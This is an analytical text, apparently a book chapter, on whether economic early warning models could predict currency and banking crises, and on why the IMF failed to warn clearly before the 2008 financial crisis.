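The models probably did poorly partly because they had no data on some of the main weaknesses in Asia, such as lax bank supervision and badly run companies. These weaknesses are hard to measure comparably across countries. *Early Warning Systems*, a review of the research, cites a study by Mulder, Perrelli and Rocha (2002) that used companies' accounts and found that heavy corporate borrowing and short-term debt made currency crises more likely and deeper.

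### How hindsight can make a model look successful

A model that fits past crises better may forecast worse. Berg and Pattillo tried to improve Frankel and Rose's model by measuring reserves against broad money instead of imports and adding a measure of openness to trade. On data up to 1996, the revised model gave 20 of 60 crashes a probability above 50 percent, compared with 10 for the original, and raised only one more false alarm. But it explained 2 percent of the variance in 1997, compared with 11 percent for the original.

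Tornell (1998) reported much better forecasts of the Asian crisis from an equation very similar to the one he had built with Sachs and Velasco. He estimated the coefficients from the 1994–95 crisis alone and used them to forecast 1997, with results about as good as those of the signals approach. This appeared to be an out-of-sample success, but the equation differed from the earlier, unsuccessful one by only a few apparently small changes.

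Such changes matter because an equation of this kind depends on many choices that theory doesn't settle. The economist has to decide which years to compare when measuring overvaluation, how to measure a lending boom, what level of reserves counts as low, and what counts as weak fundamentals. If each choice has three reasonable options, the model has 81 versions. Even if none had any predictive power, about four on average would pass a test at the 5 percent significance level by luck. With only about 20 countries in the sample, one or two outliers can decide whether a version passes.

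Tornell estimated his coefficients from 1994–95 data but chose the form of the equation after seeing what happened in 1997, so only the coefficients were tested out-of-sample. This can happen even when an economist tries just a few versions of a model, because a change that fits it more closely to recent events is likely to seem sensible. Berg and Pattillo concluded that the only tough enough test is to predict crises that occur after the model is final. Bussière and Mulder (1999) tested Tornell's model this way on the crises of 1998, and it performed poorly.

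Hindsight also affects the evidence from the US Federal Reserve. Edison (2000), an economist there, extended the signals approach to more emerging markets in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?* and added global indicators such as oil prices and US interest rates. She also lowered the threshold for a crisis from three standard deviations above the mean of the currency pressure index to 2.5, which identified more crises. In her version, the Asian economies showed signs of vulnerability months before July 1997. This result is more favourable than Berg and Pattillo's, but Edison designed her version after the crisis.

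Even with this advantage, the model often missed crises or predicted ones that did not occur. Edison thought it could help economists decide which countries to examine more closely but could not replace ordinary monitoring of each country.

The IMF's five-variable model was also designed with hindsight about the Asian crisis. It gave fairly high crisis probabilities for Thailand and Malaysia as well as for Korea and Indonesia, and a low one for the Philippines. These results were much closer to what happened than those of the original signals approach. The IMF model's forecasts after 1998 are a better guide to how well it worked.

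### The forecasts that the IMF tracked from 1999

From 1999, IMF staff recorded forecasts as they came out, so nobody could adjust the models afterward to fit the results. Borensztein told an IMF forum in November 2001 that the staff were tracking two models with a two-year horizon, DCSD and their version of the signals approach, and a few private-sector models with shorter horizons.

Berg and colleagues assessed these forecasts in 2004 and described the results as mixed. One of the two long-horizon models had performed well against guesswork and against forecasts made without a model, such as credit ratings and private analysts' scores for the risk of a currency crisis. The evidence on the other was unclear. The two private-sector models generally performed poorly. The journal version, published in December 2005, reached the same conclusions.

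Credit ratings were easy to outperform. Moody's, one of the main rating agencies, took its first negative step on the Asian crisis countries in February 1997, when it lowered its outlook for Thailand. It did not downgrade the others until the middle of that year or later. A table published by the Institute for International Economics shows that Moody's ratings for Indonesia and Malaysia were the same on 12 December 1997, five months after the crisis began, as in January 1996.

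At the forum, Borensztein also compared the models with forecasts from the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm whose analysts estimate the risk of a currency crisis over the next two years. He said the models did much better in some periods, particularly during the Asian crisis. That example may overstate the accuracy of the IMF's own model, which had the benefit of hindsight. His argument for using the models was still reasonable, because although their record was not impressive in absolute terms, he knew of no alternative that could easily beat them.

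The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited government programmes for Congress, was more critical. In *International Financial Crises* (2003), it found that the IMF's models had a high rate of false alarms and had not anticipated earlier crises well. The IMF replied that the GAO had exaggerated the importance of the models, which were only one part of how it assessed countries. The GAO answered that it had examined all six parts of the IMF's system, but had concentrated on the models and the IMF's growth forecasts because they were the only parts that were mature and quantifiable. The IMF described its process fairly, but outsiders could measure little of it. If economists combine a model's result with their own judgement and keep no record of the combined forecast, nobody can later check whether the judgement helped.

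### The investment banks' models

Deutsche Bank's Alarm Clock had the most detailed public record of any private-sector model. The bank began issuing the model's monthly forecasts for emerging-market currencies in January 2000, and Garber presented the results at the forum. Over about 20 months and 369 observations, the model signalled 48 times that a currency would fall by at least 10 percent in the coming month. Six such falls took place. The error rates Garber gave imply that the model caught two of the six and that 46 of its 48 signals were false alarms.

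A fall followed two of the 48 signals, or about 4 percent, compared with 1.6 percent of all observations. With only six falls to predict, this is very weak evidence of skill. Someone who issued 48 signals at random would have caught at least two of the six falls about 18 percent of the time.

Garber nevertheless considered this a reasonably good performance, because the bank judged the model by how much money investors would have made by following its signals, and that was about as much as the bank had calculated from past data. A false alarm usually cost an investor only the extra interest he would have earned on the currency he had sold. If he had bet against a currency that then fell by 6 or 7 percent, he made money even though the signal counted as a false alarm. A finance ministry would have no trading profits to make up for 46 false alarms.

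On rare occasions, the Alarm Clock also produced impossible results. Deutsche Bank estimated a separate model for each size of fall, and these could give a fall of at least 25 percent a higher probability than a fall of at least 5 percent, even though the second category includes the first.

A Goldman Sachs model combined the signals approach with a probit equation to predict crises three months ahead. Edison called its performance "quite reasonable". It had signalled crises in Brazil, Ecuador and Turkey, but failed to predict strong pressure on Colombia's currency. She gave no count of its false alarms, so it is hard to judge the model's accuracy from its three successes.

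Forbes instead checked whether the banks' models agreed with one another. She compared the forecasts of Deutsche Bank, Goldman Sachs and Credit Suisse First Boston for 16 countries from January to October 2001. The three models never ranked the same country as the most vulnerable in the same month. All three placed Poland among the four most vulnerable countries in February and March, Turkey in April and Argentina in July. No country was ever among the four least vulnerable in all three models.

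The three models agreed about as often as they would have by chance. If each had picked its four countries at random every month, all three would have agreed on a country about 2.5 times in ten months for the most vulnerable group, and equally often for the least vulnerable group. Forbes found four cases in the first group and none in the second. Agreement also wasn't always a useful warning. Argentina devalued in January 2002, six months after all three models had placed it in the top group, but Turkey's currency had already collapsed in February 2001, two months before they agreed on it.

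The correlations between the models' scores were also low and unstable. The correlation between the Deutsche Bank and Credit Suisse First Boston scores was 0.36 in April 2001, but in May the correlations were negative for every pair of models. Over the whole period, the correlation was about zero for Deutsche Bank and Credit Suisse First Boston and slightly positive for the other pairs.

Reinhart, who chaired the forum, was not surprised by the disagreement, because early warning models differ in what they try to predict. This may explain why a model of banking crises would disagree with a model of currency crises, but it is less convincing for these three models, which all predicted currency falls over one to three months and used many of the same variables. Borensztein thought her test was too strict and expected a longer sample to show a positive correlation. This was only an impression,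 because IMF staff had so far compared the models by eye and had not calculated the correlation between their forecasts.

Contagion, the spread of a crisis from one country to others, is one reason short-term forecasts are so difficult. Russia's crisis in 1998 spread widely. Borensztein recalled that when Brazil's currency collapsed the following year, everyone expected the crisis to spread across Latin America, but very little of it did. The Alarm Clock included variables for contagion, but Garber distrusted them. He thought they improved the fit to past data without helping to forecast, because banks and investors reorganise their business after each crisis and the next one spreads by a different route. The IMF left contagion out of its two-year models because its staff would first have had to predict which country would fall into crisis, and then which others would follow.

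### Evidence from emerging markets only

By 2005 economists had some evidence that a model could help to identify vulnerable countries, but little evidence that one could predict when a crisis would begin. Nearly all of this evidence concerned emerging-market currencies. The models that the IMF tracked were designed to predict currency crises, and Deutsche Bank left industrial countries out of its Alarm Clock model. In May 2001 the IMF introduced an assessment system that used its early warning models and covered emerging markets that borrowed heavily from international investors.

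The choice of samples also limited the evidence. Edison notes that researchers usually included a country only if it had had at least one crisis. She expected this to cause little bias in a large and varied sample. But samples chosen this way contain few countries with long records of stability, so they can't be used to test how well a model distinguishes a rich country that is safe from one that has merely not had a crisis yet.

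According to Edison, Eichengreen, Rose and Wyplosz wrote a series of papers comparing economic conditions before currency crises with those in calm periods, mainly in industrial countries. They found differences between the two for members of the European exchange rate mechanism, the system of linked currencies that Britain left in 1992, but none for the other countries. They concluded that there were no clear early warning signals of speculative attacks.

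One chapter of the IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* (2002) covered early warning systems and gave crisis probabilities from two models, DCSD and the signals approach. Another covered credit derivatives, contracts that let a bank pass the risk of a borrower's default to another investor. Neither model measured how much of this risk investors had taken on or who held it.

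## What did the IMF see and say between 2004 and 2007?

The IMF's early warning models covered only emerging markets, so in richer countries it relied on ordinary surveillance to detect a coming crisis. Its economists visited most member countries every year and reported to the executive board, whose directors represent the member governments. Twice a year the IMF also published the *World Economic Outlook*, which dealt mainly with growth, inflation and trade, and the *Global Financial Stability Report*, which dealt with banks and markets.

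*IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (Independent Evaluation Office, 2011) examined whether the IMF's economists had seen the weaknesses that made the financial system fragile between 2004 and 2007, and what they had told member countries about them. The IMF had created the Office in 2001 to assess its activities independently. The evaluators read internal and published documents and interviewed staff, directors and officials from member countries. They did not judge the IMF by whether it had predicted the date or size of the crisis. They concluded that the economists had noticed many of the weaknesses but had given few clear warnings.

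### Countries outside the Vulnerability Exercise

In 2001 the IMF began the Vulnerability Exercise, an internal ranking of emerging markets by crisis risk. The Independent Evaluation Office considered it a success. Using data from September 2007, the exercise gave a medium or high vulnerability rating to every emerging market that later asked for an IMF loan programme.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. It comes from the IMF's own review of its crisis lending, and the evaluators do not report how many countries were rated medium or high but never needed a loan. Rating every emerging market as medium would have produced the same perfect record.

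The exercise did not cover the United States, Britain or any other advanced economy. Some senior staff and executive directors had suggested adding these countries as early as 2003–04. The evaluators could not fully establish why the IMF decided against it, but some senior staff told them that informing the governments would have been uncomfortable.

The history of financial crises gave no good reason to leave out advanced economies. The Independent Evaluation Office's *Summary of Views of the Advisory Group* (2010), which records the views of ten outside economists and officials who advised the evaluators, points out that Japan had recently had a serious crisis. The statistical methods didn't rule out rich countries either, since the original sample for the signals approach included five European ones. The IMF began a Vulnerability Exercise for advanced economies only in 2009, when its staff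 calculated that the new method would have rated the United States, Britain and Iceland as high-risk on 2006 data.

### Reassuring headlines

In the *World Economic Outlook* of April 2006, IMF economists wrote that the world economy was enjoying an "extraordinary purple patch". A year later they forecast continued strong growth and thought the risks had declined since September 2006. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office found that management still called the outlook "very favorable" in August 2007, the month banks became reluctant to lend to one another.

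The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* described many elements of the coming crisis. In 2005 it warned that investors had become complacent, and that a shortage of liquidity, meaning cash or willing buyers, could amplify a fall in prices. Various editions also noted that plentiful money was pushing asset prices above what economic conditions justified, and that new financial instruments were moving credit risk from banks to other investors. But the report did not estimate how large these problems were, and its overall judgement was usually reassuring.

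In April 2006, a few months before house prices peaked in the United States, the IMF discussed the growing share of unconventional mortgages there. It concluded that a slower housing market would probably have a limited effect on the financial sector, because few borrowers had defaulted in the past and because lenders bundled loans together and sold them to investors, a practice called securitisation.

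A team of IMF financial experts identified the flaw in this argument in the same year. In a background paper for talks among five large economies, they pointed out that default records for the newer types of mortgage covered only a short period. Banks in several countries were heavily exposed to American mortgages through the securities they had bought, and the experts said the ultimate effects of transferring this risk were largely unknown. They thought hidden concentrations of risk could spread a crisis from one institution to another. This fairly accurately described what happened in 2007 and 2008, but according to the evaluators nobody at the IMF followed it up.

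Some officials in member countries told the evaluators they had received a "laundry list" of risks in no order of priority. Many had time to read only the executive summaries. The IMF was in effect publishing indicators without thresholds, so a finance minister could not tell a signal from routine caution.

The IMF repeatedly stressed only one risk, a collapse of the dollar. The United States was importing far more than it exported and borrowing the difference from abroad. IMF economists feared that foreign investors would suddenly sell their dollar assets, which would push up American interest rates and cause a world recession. When the crisis came, investors instead bought dollars for safety, and interest rates fell to new lows. The foreign borrowing did matter, because it had helped keep interest rates low and push up asset prices. But the IMF's warnings about it did not generally mention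 the risks building up in large financial institutions.

Banerji (2010), in a background paper for *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis*, found that the IMF's main messages were just as optimistic in confidential settings as in public, even though a private warning would be less likely to alarm investors. At a restricted board session in July 2007, for example, staff raised their growth forecast.

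Some people inside the IMF did object, but their objections had little effect on what it published. In spring 2005 one executive director said the staff's favourable assessment described "the calm before the storm", and that autumn one department warned that the most damaging bubbles last long enough for almost every institution to believe in them. Most staff reviewers did not accept the claim in the 2006 *Global Financial Stability Report* that financial innovation was making banks more resilient.

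### The United States

In 1999 the IMF and the World Bank started the Financial Sector Assessment Program, in which specialists examine a country's banks, markets and regulators in detail. Participation was voluntary. The IMF repeatedly asked the United States to take part between 2004 and 2007, and the authorities declined each time.

In their annual reports on the US economy, IMF staff mostly shared the Federal Reserve's views, according to the Independent Evaluation Office. They worried mainly about the country's foreign borrowing, and their main advice was to reduce the budget deficit. In 2006, economists in another IMF department found that foreign borrowing had closely followed household saving and investment and had little connection with the budget. Staff advising the United States still gave little attention to household borrowing.

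IMF staff praised securitisation for spreading risk. In 2006 they wrote that credit rating agencies were "uniquely positioned" to assess complicated financial products. They first analysed subprime mortgages in their report of July 2007, more than six months after the problems surfaced. In that report they described the main commercial and investment banks as financially sound, partly because the banks were profitable and had plenty of capital. They also expected a soft landing for the economy.

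Profits and capital were poor evidence that the banks were safe. Capital ratios had already proved misleading in Rojas-Suarez's study of Latin American banks, and high profits can mean that banks are taking more risk. A senior IMF official later admitted to the evaluators that the profits of American and British banks were one of the main warning signs the IMF missed.

IMF staff instead treated these profits as an example to other countries. They told Germany in 2006 that its banks were not yet as profitable as those elsewhere and needed to innovate more, and they compared Canada's cautious banks unfavourably with American ones in 2007. The evaluators think that some of the rules the IMF wanted these countries to relax helped protect them in the crisis.

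A full assessment of the American financial system would probably not have produced a warning. Britain had a follow-up assessment in February 2006. The specialists noted that banks were relying more on funding from financial markets and that subprime lending was growing, but they called the British banking system one of the strongest among advanced economies. IMF staff wrote in 2009 that their usual methods might not have identified the subprime problem in the United States.

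Switzerland is better evidence for the value of an assessment. In May 2007, IMF specialists warned about the heavy borrowing and foreign exposure of the two largest Swiss banks, and said a sharp fall in American house prices could cause trouble for Switzerland. But the annual report on the economy still played down the risks to the financial system as a whole.

### Iceland

The assets of Iceland's banks grew from about 100 percent of GDP in 2003 to almost 1,000 percent. At that size, a 10 percent loss would equal a year's GDP, far more than a government could easily raise to rescue its banks.

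The Independent Evaluation Office found that IMF staff mentioned the size of Iceland's banks in their 2007 report but did not treat it as an urgent danger. They were more concerned that the economy might overheat. They called Iceland's medium-term prospects "enviable" and thought its banks could withstand large shocks. When the board discussed the report, one member objected that Iceland was operating like a hedge fund by borrowing abroad to buy foreign assets. Investment banks had also raised doubts about Iceland's three largest banks. The IMF then went about six months without a mission chief, the economist who leads its work on a country, for Iceland.

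In August 2008 the IMF produced two reports on Iceland that gave contradictory impressions. In an update on the financial system, specialists listed many weaknesses but concluded from stress tests that the banks were resilient. They counted the banks' growing deposits from foreign savers as an improvement and mentioned only in passing that such savers might withdraw their money quickly. In the annual report on the economy, other staff warned that Iceland could face severe financial strain if it had prolonged trouble borrowing abroad.

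IMF staff knew how large the banks had become, without needing a complicated model or secret data, but they misjudged the importance of that figure. In a report that went to the board in February 2007, an internal task force chose the IMF's earlier work on Iceland as a useful example of how to analyse the links between finance and the wider economy. It also listed the 2006 report on the United States among its examples of best practice.

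### Rajan's warning at Jackson Hole

Raghuram Rajan, the IMF's chief economist, spoke in August 2005 at the Federal Reserve's annual conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. He argued that financial innovation could expose countries to more turmoil than before, even though it let investors spread risk more widely.

He first argued that professional investment managers increasingly had reasons to take risks, especially when interest rates were low, and that this could push asset prices far from their underlying value. He was also concerned about the rapid growth of credit default swaps. He warned that if confidence failed, banks might stop lending to one another, which could cause a full-blown liquidity crisis. He asked central banks and regulators to be more vigilant and to prepare for a downturn that was unlikely but would be very costly.

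Rajan identified a vulnerability and explained how it could turn into a crisis, though he did not predict when the crisis would come or mention subprime mortgages. Two years later, banks did stop lending to one another. The IMF put the speech on its website, and he repeated the argument elsewhere, but the Independent Evaluation Office found that it did not influence the IMF's work programme or main publications.

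The evaluators heard several explanations for this. The most common was that staff saw financial markets as inherently stable and thought the danger was improbable. Some said that others at the IMF had resented Rajan for taking the lead on financial matters.

Even if the staff were right about the probability, that was a poor reason to drop the subject, because Rajan's argument depended on how much damage a crisis would do. If a missed crisis does 20 times as much damage as a false alarm, a warning is worthwhile when the probability of a crisis exceeds about 5 percent.

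### Why did the doubts have so little effect?

The Independent Evaluation Office put much of the blame on groupthink, the tendency of a close-knit group to avoid questioning its basic assumptions. Most IMF staff were macroeconomists, and they generally believed that market discipline would keep financial institutions out of serious trouble and that crises were unlikely in advanced economies.

Their models reinforced this belief. The IMF relied heavily on dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, which represent an economy as households and firms that plan ahead and respond to unexpected shocks. The versions used before the crisis included money and asset markets in only the simplest form, so they were of little use for studying how financial trouble might cause a recession. Many economists outside the IMF also overlooked this link. Olivier Blanchard, the IMF's chief economist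 in 2009, admitted that until recently he had thought finance was relatively unimportant for the ups and downs of the economy.

IMF staff sometimes used other methods that included the financial sector, such as studying balance sheets to compare what households or firms owned with what they owed. These methods could still mislead because the staff did not allow for the possibility that asset prices were inflated. A family that owes $300,000 on a house worth $400,000 appears solvent, but if the price falls by 30 percent, to $280,000, the family owes more than the house is worth.

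Stress tests had a different weakness. The tester assumes a shock, such as a fall in house prices, estimates each bank's losses, and checks whether the bank has enough capital to absorb them. The IMF's tests typically stopped at this first round of losses. In a real crisis, a weakened bank may have to sell assets, which lowers prices and causes losses at other banks. Lenders may also withdraw their money from a bank that would have passed the test. The assumed shocks were also often too mild, partly because national authorities were sensitive about severe scenarios.

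The IMF's departments also worked too separately to combine what they knew. Almost half of the survey respondents in the departments that monitor individual countries said they seldom or never used the *Global Financial Stability Report*. The people preparing a report usually received comments from other departments too late to make major changes. The advisory group said the IMF treated its financial experts as inferior to its macroeconomists.

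IMF staff were reluctant to challenge the central banks and regulators of large countries, which had more data on their banks and many highly qualified economists. Some staff also felt that the governments owned the IMF. The evaluators found no sign that American officials had openly pressed the IMF to change its reports on the United States. Officials in some other large advanced economies did press staff to soften their criticism, and one staff member described the final meetings as negotiations over wording.

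A comparison of Britain and Ireland suggests that the IMF's silence had causes besides poor models. The same unit of its European department covered both countries, which had similar property booms. IMF staff warned about the risks to Irish banks from an overheated property market, but in Britain they focused on how falling house prices might affect consumer spending. Deference to the larger country is a plausible explanation, although this is only one pair of countries. Even in Ireland's case, IMF specialists still described the outlook for the financial system as positive in mid-2006.

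Several senior staff told the evaluators that expressing strong dissent could "ruin one's career", while nobody suffered for repeating the prevailing view, even if it proved wrong. A false alarm could damage an IMF economist's career, but a missed crisis would hardly hurt it if his colleagues had missed it too. He therefore had a personal reason to stay silent unless he was nearly certain, even when a less certain warning would have been worthwhile for member countries.

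### Would better data have helped?

The Independent Evaluation Office concluded that missing data was not a core reason for the failure. IMF staff had ignored or misread much of the data they already had, such as figures on credit growth, household debt and how heavily financial firms were borrowing. Despite gaps in the data, they had praised the financial systems of rich countries and warned emerging markets, for which they often had less information. The evaluators also noted that in April 2008 the IMF estimated, without access to any new data, that financial-sector losses could reach $1 trillion.

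IMF staff rejected this conclusion in their formal reply. They said they had lacked information on risks in the shadow banking system, assets and debts that banks kept off their balance sheets, and links between institutions, so they could not tell whether securitisation was spreading risk or concentrating it. They added that supervisors had resisted sharing data on the most important institutions. But the evaluators wrote that teams working on advanced economies typically received the information they requested. Both accounts could be true if staff seldom asked for data that they expected supervisors to refuse.

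The estimate of April 2008 does not settle the matter, because by then the crisis had begun and the economists knew which assets to examine. But the staff's argument is a better excuse for misjudging how far the losses would spread than for failing to see that countries were vulnerable, because figures on total credit and household debt were available. If the economists could not tell where the risk from securitised loans had gone, they had no good basis for writing that securitisation had made the system safer.

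### Was the evaluation too wise after the event?

The evaluators openly used hindsight because they wanted to draw lessons more than to hold people to account. Hindsight made it easier to pick out the risks that had mattered. Between 2004 and 2008, IMF staff also told the board about oil prices, inflation and avian flu. An economist reading the same material in 2006 would not have known which of these concerns deserved the most attention.

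IMF staff complained that the evaluators had quoted selectively. They said they had mentioned many of the weaknesses in their reports on Britain and the United States but had misjudged their importance for the whole system. This fairly corrects any claim that staff saw nothing, but it hardly contradicts the evaluators' main finding that the IMF identified risks and did not warn about them clearly.

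The staff had a stronger objection to the charge of groupthink, which they called "as much a description as an explanation". They thought IMF economists had probably considered dissenting opinions but given more weight to the much larger body of mainstream evidence. They pointed out that most financial experts, from many countries and backgrounds, had also failed to foresee the crisis. The people the evaluators praised for foresight were mainly macroeconomists with doctorates from American and British universities, much like the IMF's own staff.

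This makes it doubtful that a more varied staff would have foreseen the crisis, but it does not explain why the IMF did so little with the dissent it already had. Its chief economist, a team of its financial experts and several directors had expressed concern before the crisis. That suggests the organisation handled dissent poorly, whatever its economists believed on average. The evidence about careers is less certain because it comes largely from interviews after the crisis, when people had good reason to remember their private doubts and to blame their superiors.

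In a personal article for VoxEU, Biagio Bossone, who had contributed to the evaluation, put more weight on American influence. He argued that the United States shaped the IMF's thinking even without giving instructions, partly through the economic ideas that dominated American universities, businesses and government. The United States had also encouraged the IMF to concentrate on exchange rates and trade imbalances, and had refused an assessment of its own financial system. The refusal showed how little power the IMF had over its largest member, but it probably mattered less than the shared ideas, since the British authorities had allowed a follow-up assessment and the IMF had found nothing alarming.

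The evaluators also recommended that the IMF be readier to err on the side of emphasising risks when an issue affects the whole financial system. The staff objected that this could produce routine lists of dangers and more false alarms, which would lead governments to take the IMF less seriously. Neither side estimated how much harm a false alarm or a missed crisis does, so they had no way to decide how many extra false alarms would be acceptable.

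### What did the IMF change?

In January 2011 the IMF's managing director, Dominique Strauss-Kahn, called the failure to warn "a humbling fact" and broadly endorsed the recommendations. The IMF (2011) listed several reforms already under way, including a new Early Warning Exercise. It had also made financial stability assessments mandatory for countries whose financial systems matter to the rest of the world. This was the most direct remedy for the earlier refusal by the United States, which could no longer decline an assessment.

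The IMF was less willing to create a separate group to challenge its views. The Independent Evaluation Office had proposed a unit that would report directly to management and study unlikely but severe events. Staff replied that the Early Warning Exercise already did this, and the executive board did not agree to create the unit, according to the IMF's *Implementation Plan in Response to Board-Endorsed Recommendations for the IEO Evaluation* (2012). In a later evaluation, the Office proposed annual assessments of the five to seven largest financial centres. The IMF's *Statement by the Managing Director* did not support this proposal.

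Many of the recommendations had been made before. A 1995 review of the IMF's monitoring of Mexico found that the IMF's culture did not encourage frank discussion of risks. Reviews in 1999, 2001 and 2005 called for closer links between its work on financial markets and its work on individual countries. According to the Independent Evaluation Office's *Recurring Issues from a Decade of Evaluation* (2014), an outside committee observed in 2013 that recommendations the IMF considered complete tended to reappear in later evaluations.

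Evidence on whether the reforms worked is mixed. The Independent Evaluation Office's later report on the euro area crises criticised an attitude at the IMF that "Europe is different" and deserved different treatment. IMF management and staff also failed to cooperate properly with the evaluators, according to a commentary on the report from the Peterson Institute, an economics research organisation in Washington. The Office's *IMF Financial Surveillance* (2019) was more positive. It found that the IMF had substantially improved its monitoring of the financial sector, although no major crisis had yet tested the changes.

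### The early warning models that nobody ran

The IMF was not running early warning models on the countries where the crisis began, so its failure before 2008 is weak evidence of whether such models could have detected the crisis. The DSGE models did not serve the IMF well, but economists used them to analyse policy and the normal ups and downs of an economy, not as early warning systems.

Applying the IMF's existing early warning model to the United States would probably not have helped. It was designed to predict currency crises, and the dollar did not collapse. Two of its five variables depended on foreign currency reserves, which matter much less to a country that can borrow in its own currency. None measured house prices, household debt or how heavily banks were borrowing.

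The IMF would have needed a model of banking crises in advanced economies, but earlier research gave it only modest reason to trust one. In the study by Reinhart and colleagues, even the best single indicator of banking crises gave mostly false alarms. With such a model, IMF management might have had to give the American authorities a warning that was probably wrong.

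## Did the data available in 2006 point to the 2008 crisis?

After the crisis, economists used pre-crisis data to test whether an early warning system for rich countries would have worked. They disagreed, partly because they asked different questions. Some compared countries with one another to see whether conditions in 2006 explained which suffered most, while others compared each country with its own past to see whether anything looked abnormal before the crisis.

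### More than sixty possible causes

In *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis*, Rose and Spiegel (2009) found very little in data from 2006 or earlier that pointed to the crisis. They compared 107 rich and middle-income countries on over sixty possible causes, including bank regulation, credit, house and share prices, foreign debt, reserves, government budgets and corruption.

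They first needed a measure of how hard the crisis had hit each country. No single statistic captures this, so they treated severity as a hidden quantity that they could observe only through its effects. They used four effects: the growth of GDP in 2008, the change in share prices, the change in the country's credit rating, and the change in its currency against the Special Drawing Right, a unit that the IMF bases on several major currencies. The model has two equations:

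y_ij = β_j ξ_i + υ_ij

ξ_i = γ₁x_i1 + γ₂x_i2 + … + ζ_i

In the first equation, ξ_i is the hidden severity of the crisis in country i, y_ij is one of the four effects, and β_j is how strongly severity influences that effect. In the second, the x terms are possible causes and the γ terms are their weights. υ_ij and ζ_i are what the equations leave unexplained. Rose and Spiegel estimate both equations together and set β to 1 for share prices, so ξ is on the same scale as a percentage change in share prices, and a lower value means a worse crisis.

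They kept population and income in every version of the model and added the other causes one at a time. Richer countries suffered more. If one country was twice as rich as another with the same population, the model estimated that its crisis was more severe, equivalent to an extra fall in share prices of about five percentage points. IMF staff had instead believed that crises were unlikely in advanced economies.

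Most of the other causes made no clear difference. In sixty tests at the 5 percent significance level, about three variables with no real effect would appear significant by chance. Only the rise in the stock market's value relative to GDP between 2003 and 2006 stood out in every version. Its estimated effect was about five times its standard error, too large to put down to chance. But the result may be partly mechanical, because share prices are also one of the four measures of severity, and a market that has risen steeply has further to fall.

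The estimated effect of house prices was in the expected direction, but the standard error was nearly twice as large as the estimate, so Rose and Spiegel could not tell whether house prices mattered. Countries with larger current account deficits fared worse in the main version of the model, but this effect disappeared when the model allowed for differences between regions.

Rose and Spiegel were pessimistic about early warning systems. They knew when the crisis had happened and which countries it had hit, but they still could not explain the pattern. An early warning system would have to do better before anyone knew whether, when or where a crisis would happen.

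In a companion paper on 85 countries, Rose and Spiegel tested whether the crisis spread from the United States, so that a country's links to America mattered more than its own condition. Countries that held many American assets or exported a lot to the United States fared no worse than others, and perhaps slightly better. In a later update, *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the Crisis*, they tried other measures of severity, other groups of countries and possible causes that other researchers had used successfully. They again found few reliable indicators, although countries with current account surpluses seemed better protected.

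### Which countries did the crisis hit hardest?

The measure of severity is a weak point in this research. Rose and Spiegel first combined the four effects in a simpler calculation and ranked the countries. Iceland came first by a wide margin, which is plausible because its share prices fell by 90 percent. But New Zealand came eighth, Canada 24th and the United States only 27th. Argentina came fourth, though its economy grew by 6 percent in 2008. Japan was close to the bottom of their list of 40 countries, although its output fell steeply from the last quarter of the year.

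The currency measure explains some of this. The dollar and the yen both rose in 2008, and the calculation treats a stronger currency as a sign that a country was less affected. Rose and Spiegel noted this problem in Japan's case and took it as a reason for caution. They were measuring a general economic shock, and a banking collapse was only one part of it. An indicator could therefore have correctly predicted the bank failures in New York and London and still have done badly in their test.

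They also measured credit mainly by its level relative to GDP in 2006, which makes a boom hard to see. A high level may be normal for a rich country with a long-established banking system, while a poorer country with a lower level may have doubled its borrowing in five years.

Comparing countries with one another may also reveal little if credit is dangerously high in almost all of them. A researcher would have to compare 2006 with earlier years to notice the danger.

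### Did reserves protect countries?

*Are Leading Indicators of Financial Crises Useful for Assessing Country Vulnerability?* (Frankel and Saravelos, 2010) took its indicators from earlier research instead of asking what might have caused this particular crisis. It reviewed 83 studies and counted how often each type of indicator had been statistically significant. Reserves were significant in 50 studies and the real exchange rate in 48. No other indicator was significant in more than 25, and credit growth was significant in 22.

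They then tested whether these indicators explained which countries suffered in 2008–09. They measured this in six ways: falls in GDP, industrial production, share prices and the currency; losses of reserves; and whether the country needed an IMF programme. Countries with more reserves in 2007 did consistently better. Countries whose currencies had recently risen in real terms had larger devaluations.

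The count of earlier studies favors indicators that many researchers tested. It also mainly shows what predicts currency crises, because most of the studies defined a crisis at least partly by the exchange rate. A few of the 83 studies are about the 2008 crisis itself, but without the seven most recent studies, reserves and the real exchange rate would still lead, with 45 each out of 76.

Other researchers disagreed about reserves. Frankel and Saravelos describe two of their studies, by Obstfeld, Shambaugh and Taylor (2009) and by Berkmen and colleagues (2009). The table compares these two studies with the two larger ones.

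| Study | Measure of severity | Did reserves help? |
|---|---|---|
| Obstfeld and colleagues | Fall of the currency against the dollar in 2008 | Only reserves above the level their model predicted |
| Berkmen and colleagues | Cuts to growth forecasts for 2009 | Little evidence |
| Rose and Spiegel | GDP, share prices, credit rating and currency, mainly in 2008 | Not reliably |
| Frankel and Saravelos | Six separate measures, late 2008 to early 2009 | Yes |

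In the published version of their paper, *Can Leading Indicators Assess Country Vulnerability?* (2012), Frankel and Saravelos wrote that their choice of dates probably explained their stronger results. The crisis reached most of the world in the second half of 2008, and economies were still shrinking in early 2009, so figures for the calendar year 2008 combine months of growth with months of collapse and miss some of the damage. The dates are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Rose and Spiegel's update also covered the recession of 2008–09.

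The choice of measure probably matters too. A country with few reserves is more likely to need an IMF loan whatever the cause of its trouble, so an indicator based on reserves has an advantage when IMF loans are the measure. The evidence for reserves is also strong when the measure is currency depreciation. Rose and Spiegel cite Fratzscher (2009), which found that currencies fell by an average of 23 percent against the dollar in countries with below-average reserves and by 7 percent in the others. For growth forecasts, Berkmen and colleagues found that rapid credit growth and heavy borrowing in the financial system mattered more.

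Reserves seem to have helped countries withstand a shock from abroad, but they could not have shown that the shock would begin in the United States, where reserves matter little. An IMF economist who ranked countries by reserves would have worried most about emerging markets, which the IMF was already watching.

### How the credit-to-GDP gap works

In *Assessing the risk of banking crises*, Borio and Lowe (2002) proposed an indicator that could apply to rich countries. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks from Basel, published the article. Borio and Lowe expected banking crises to follow when credit and asset prices had both grown unusually fast for a long time. High asset prices can fall a long way, and high debt makes such a fall hard for borrowers and banks to absorb.

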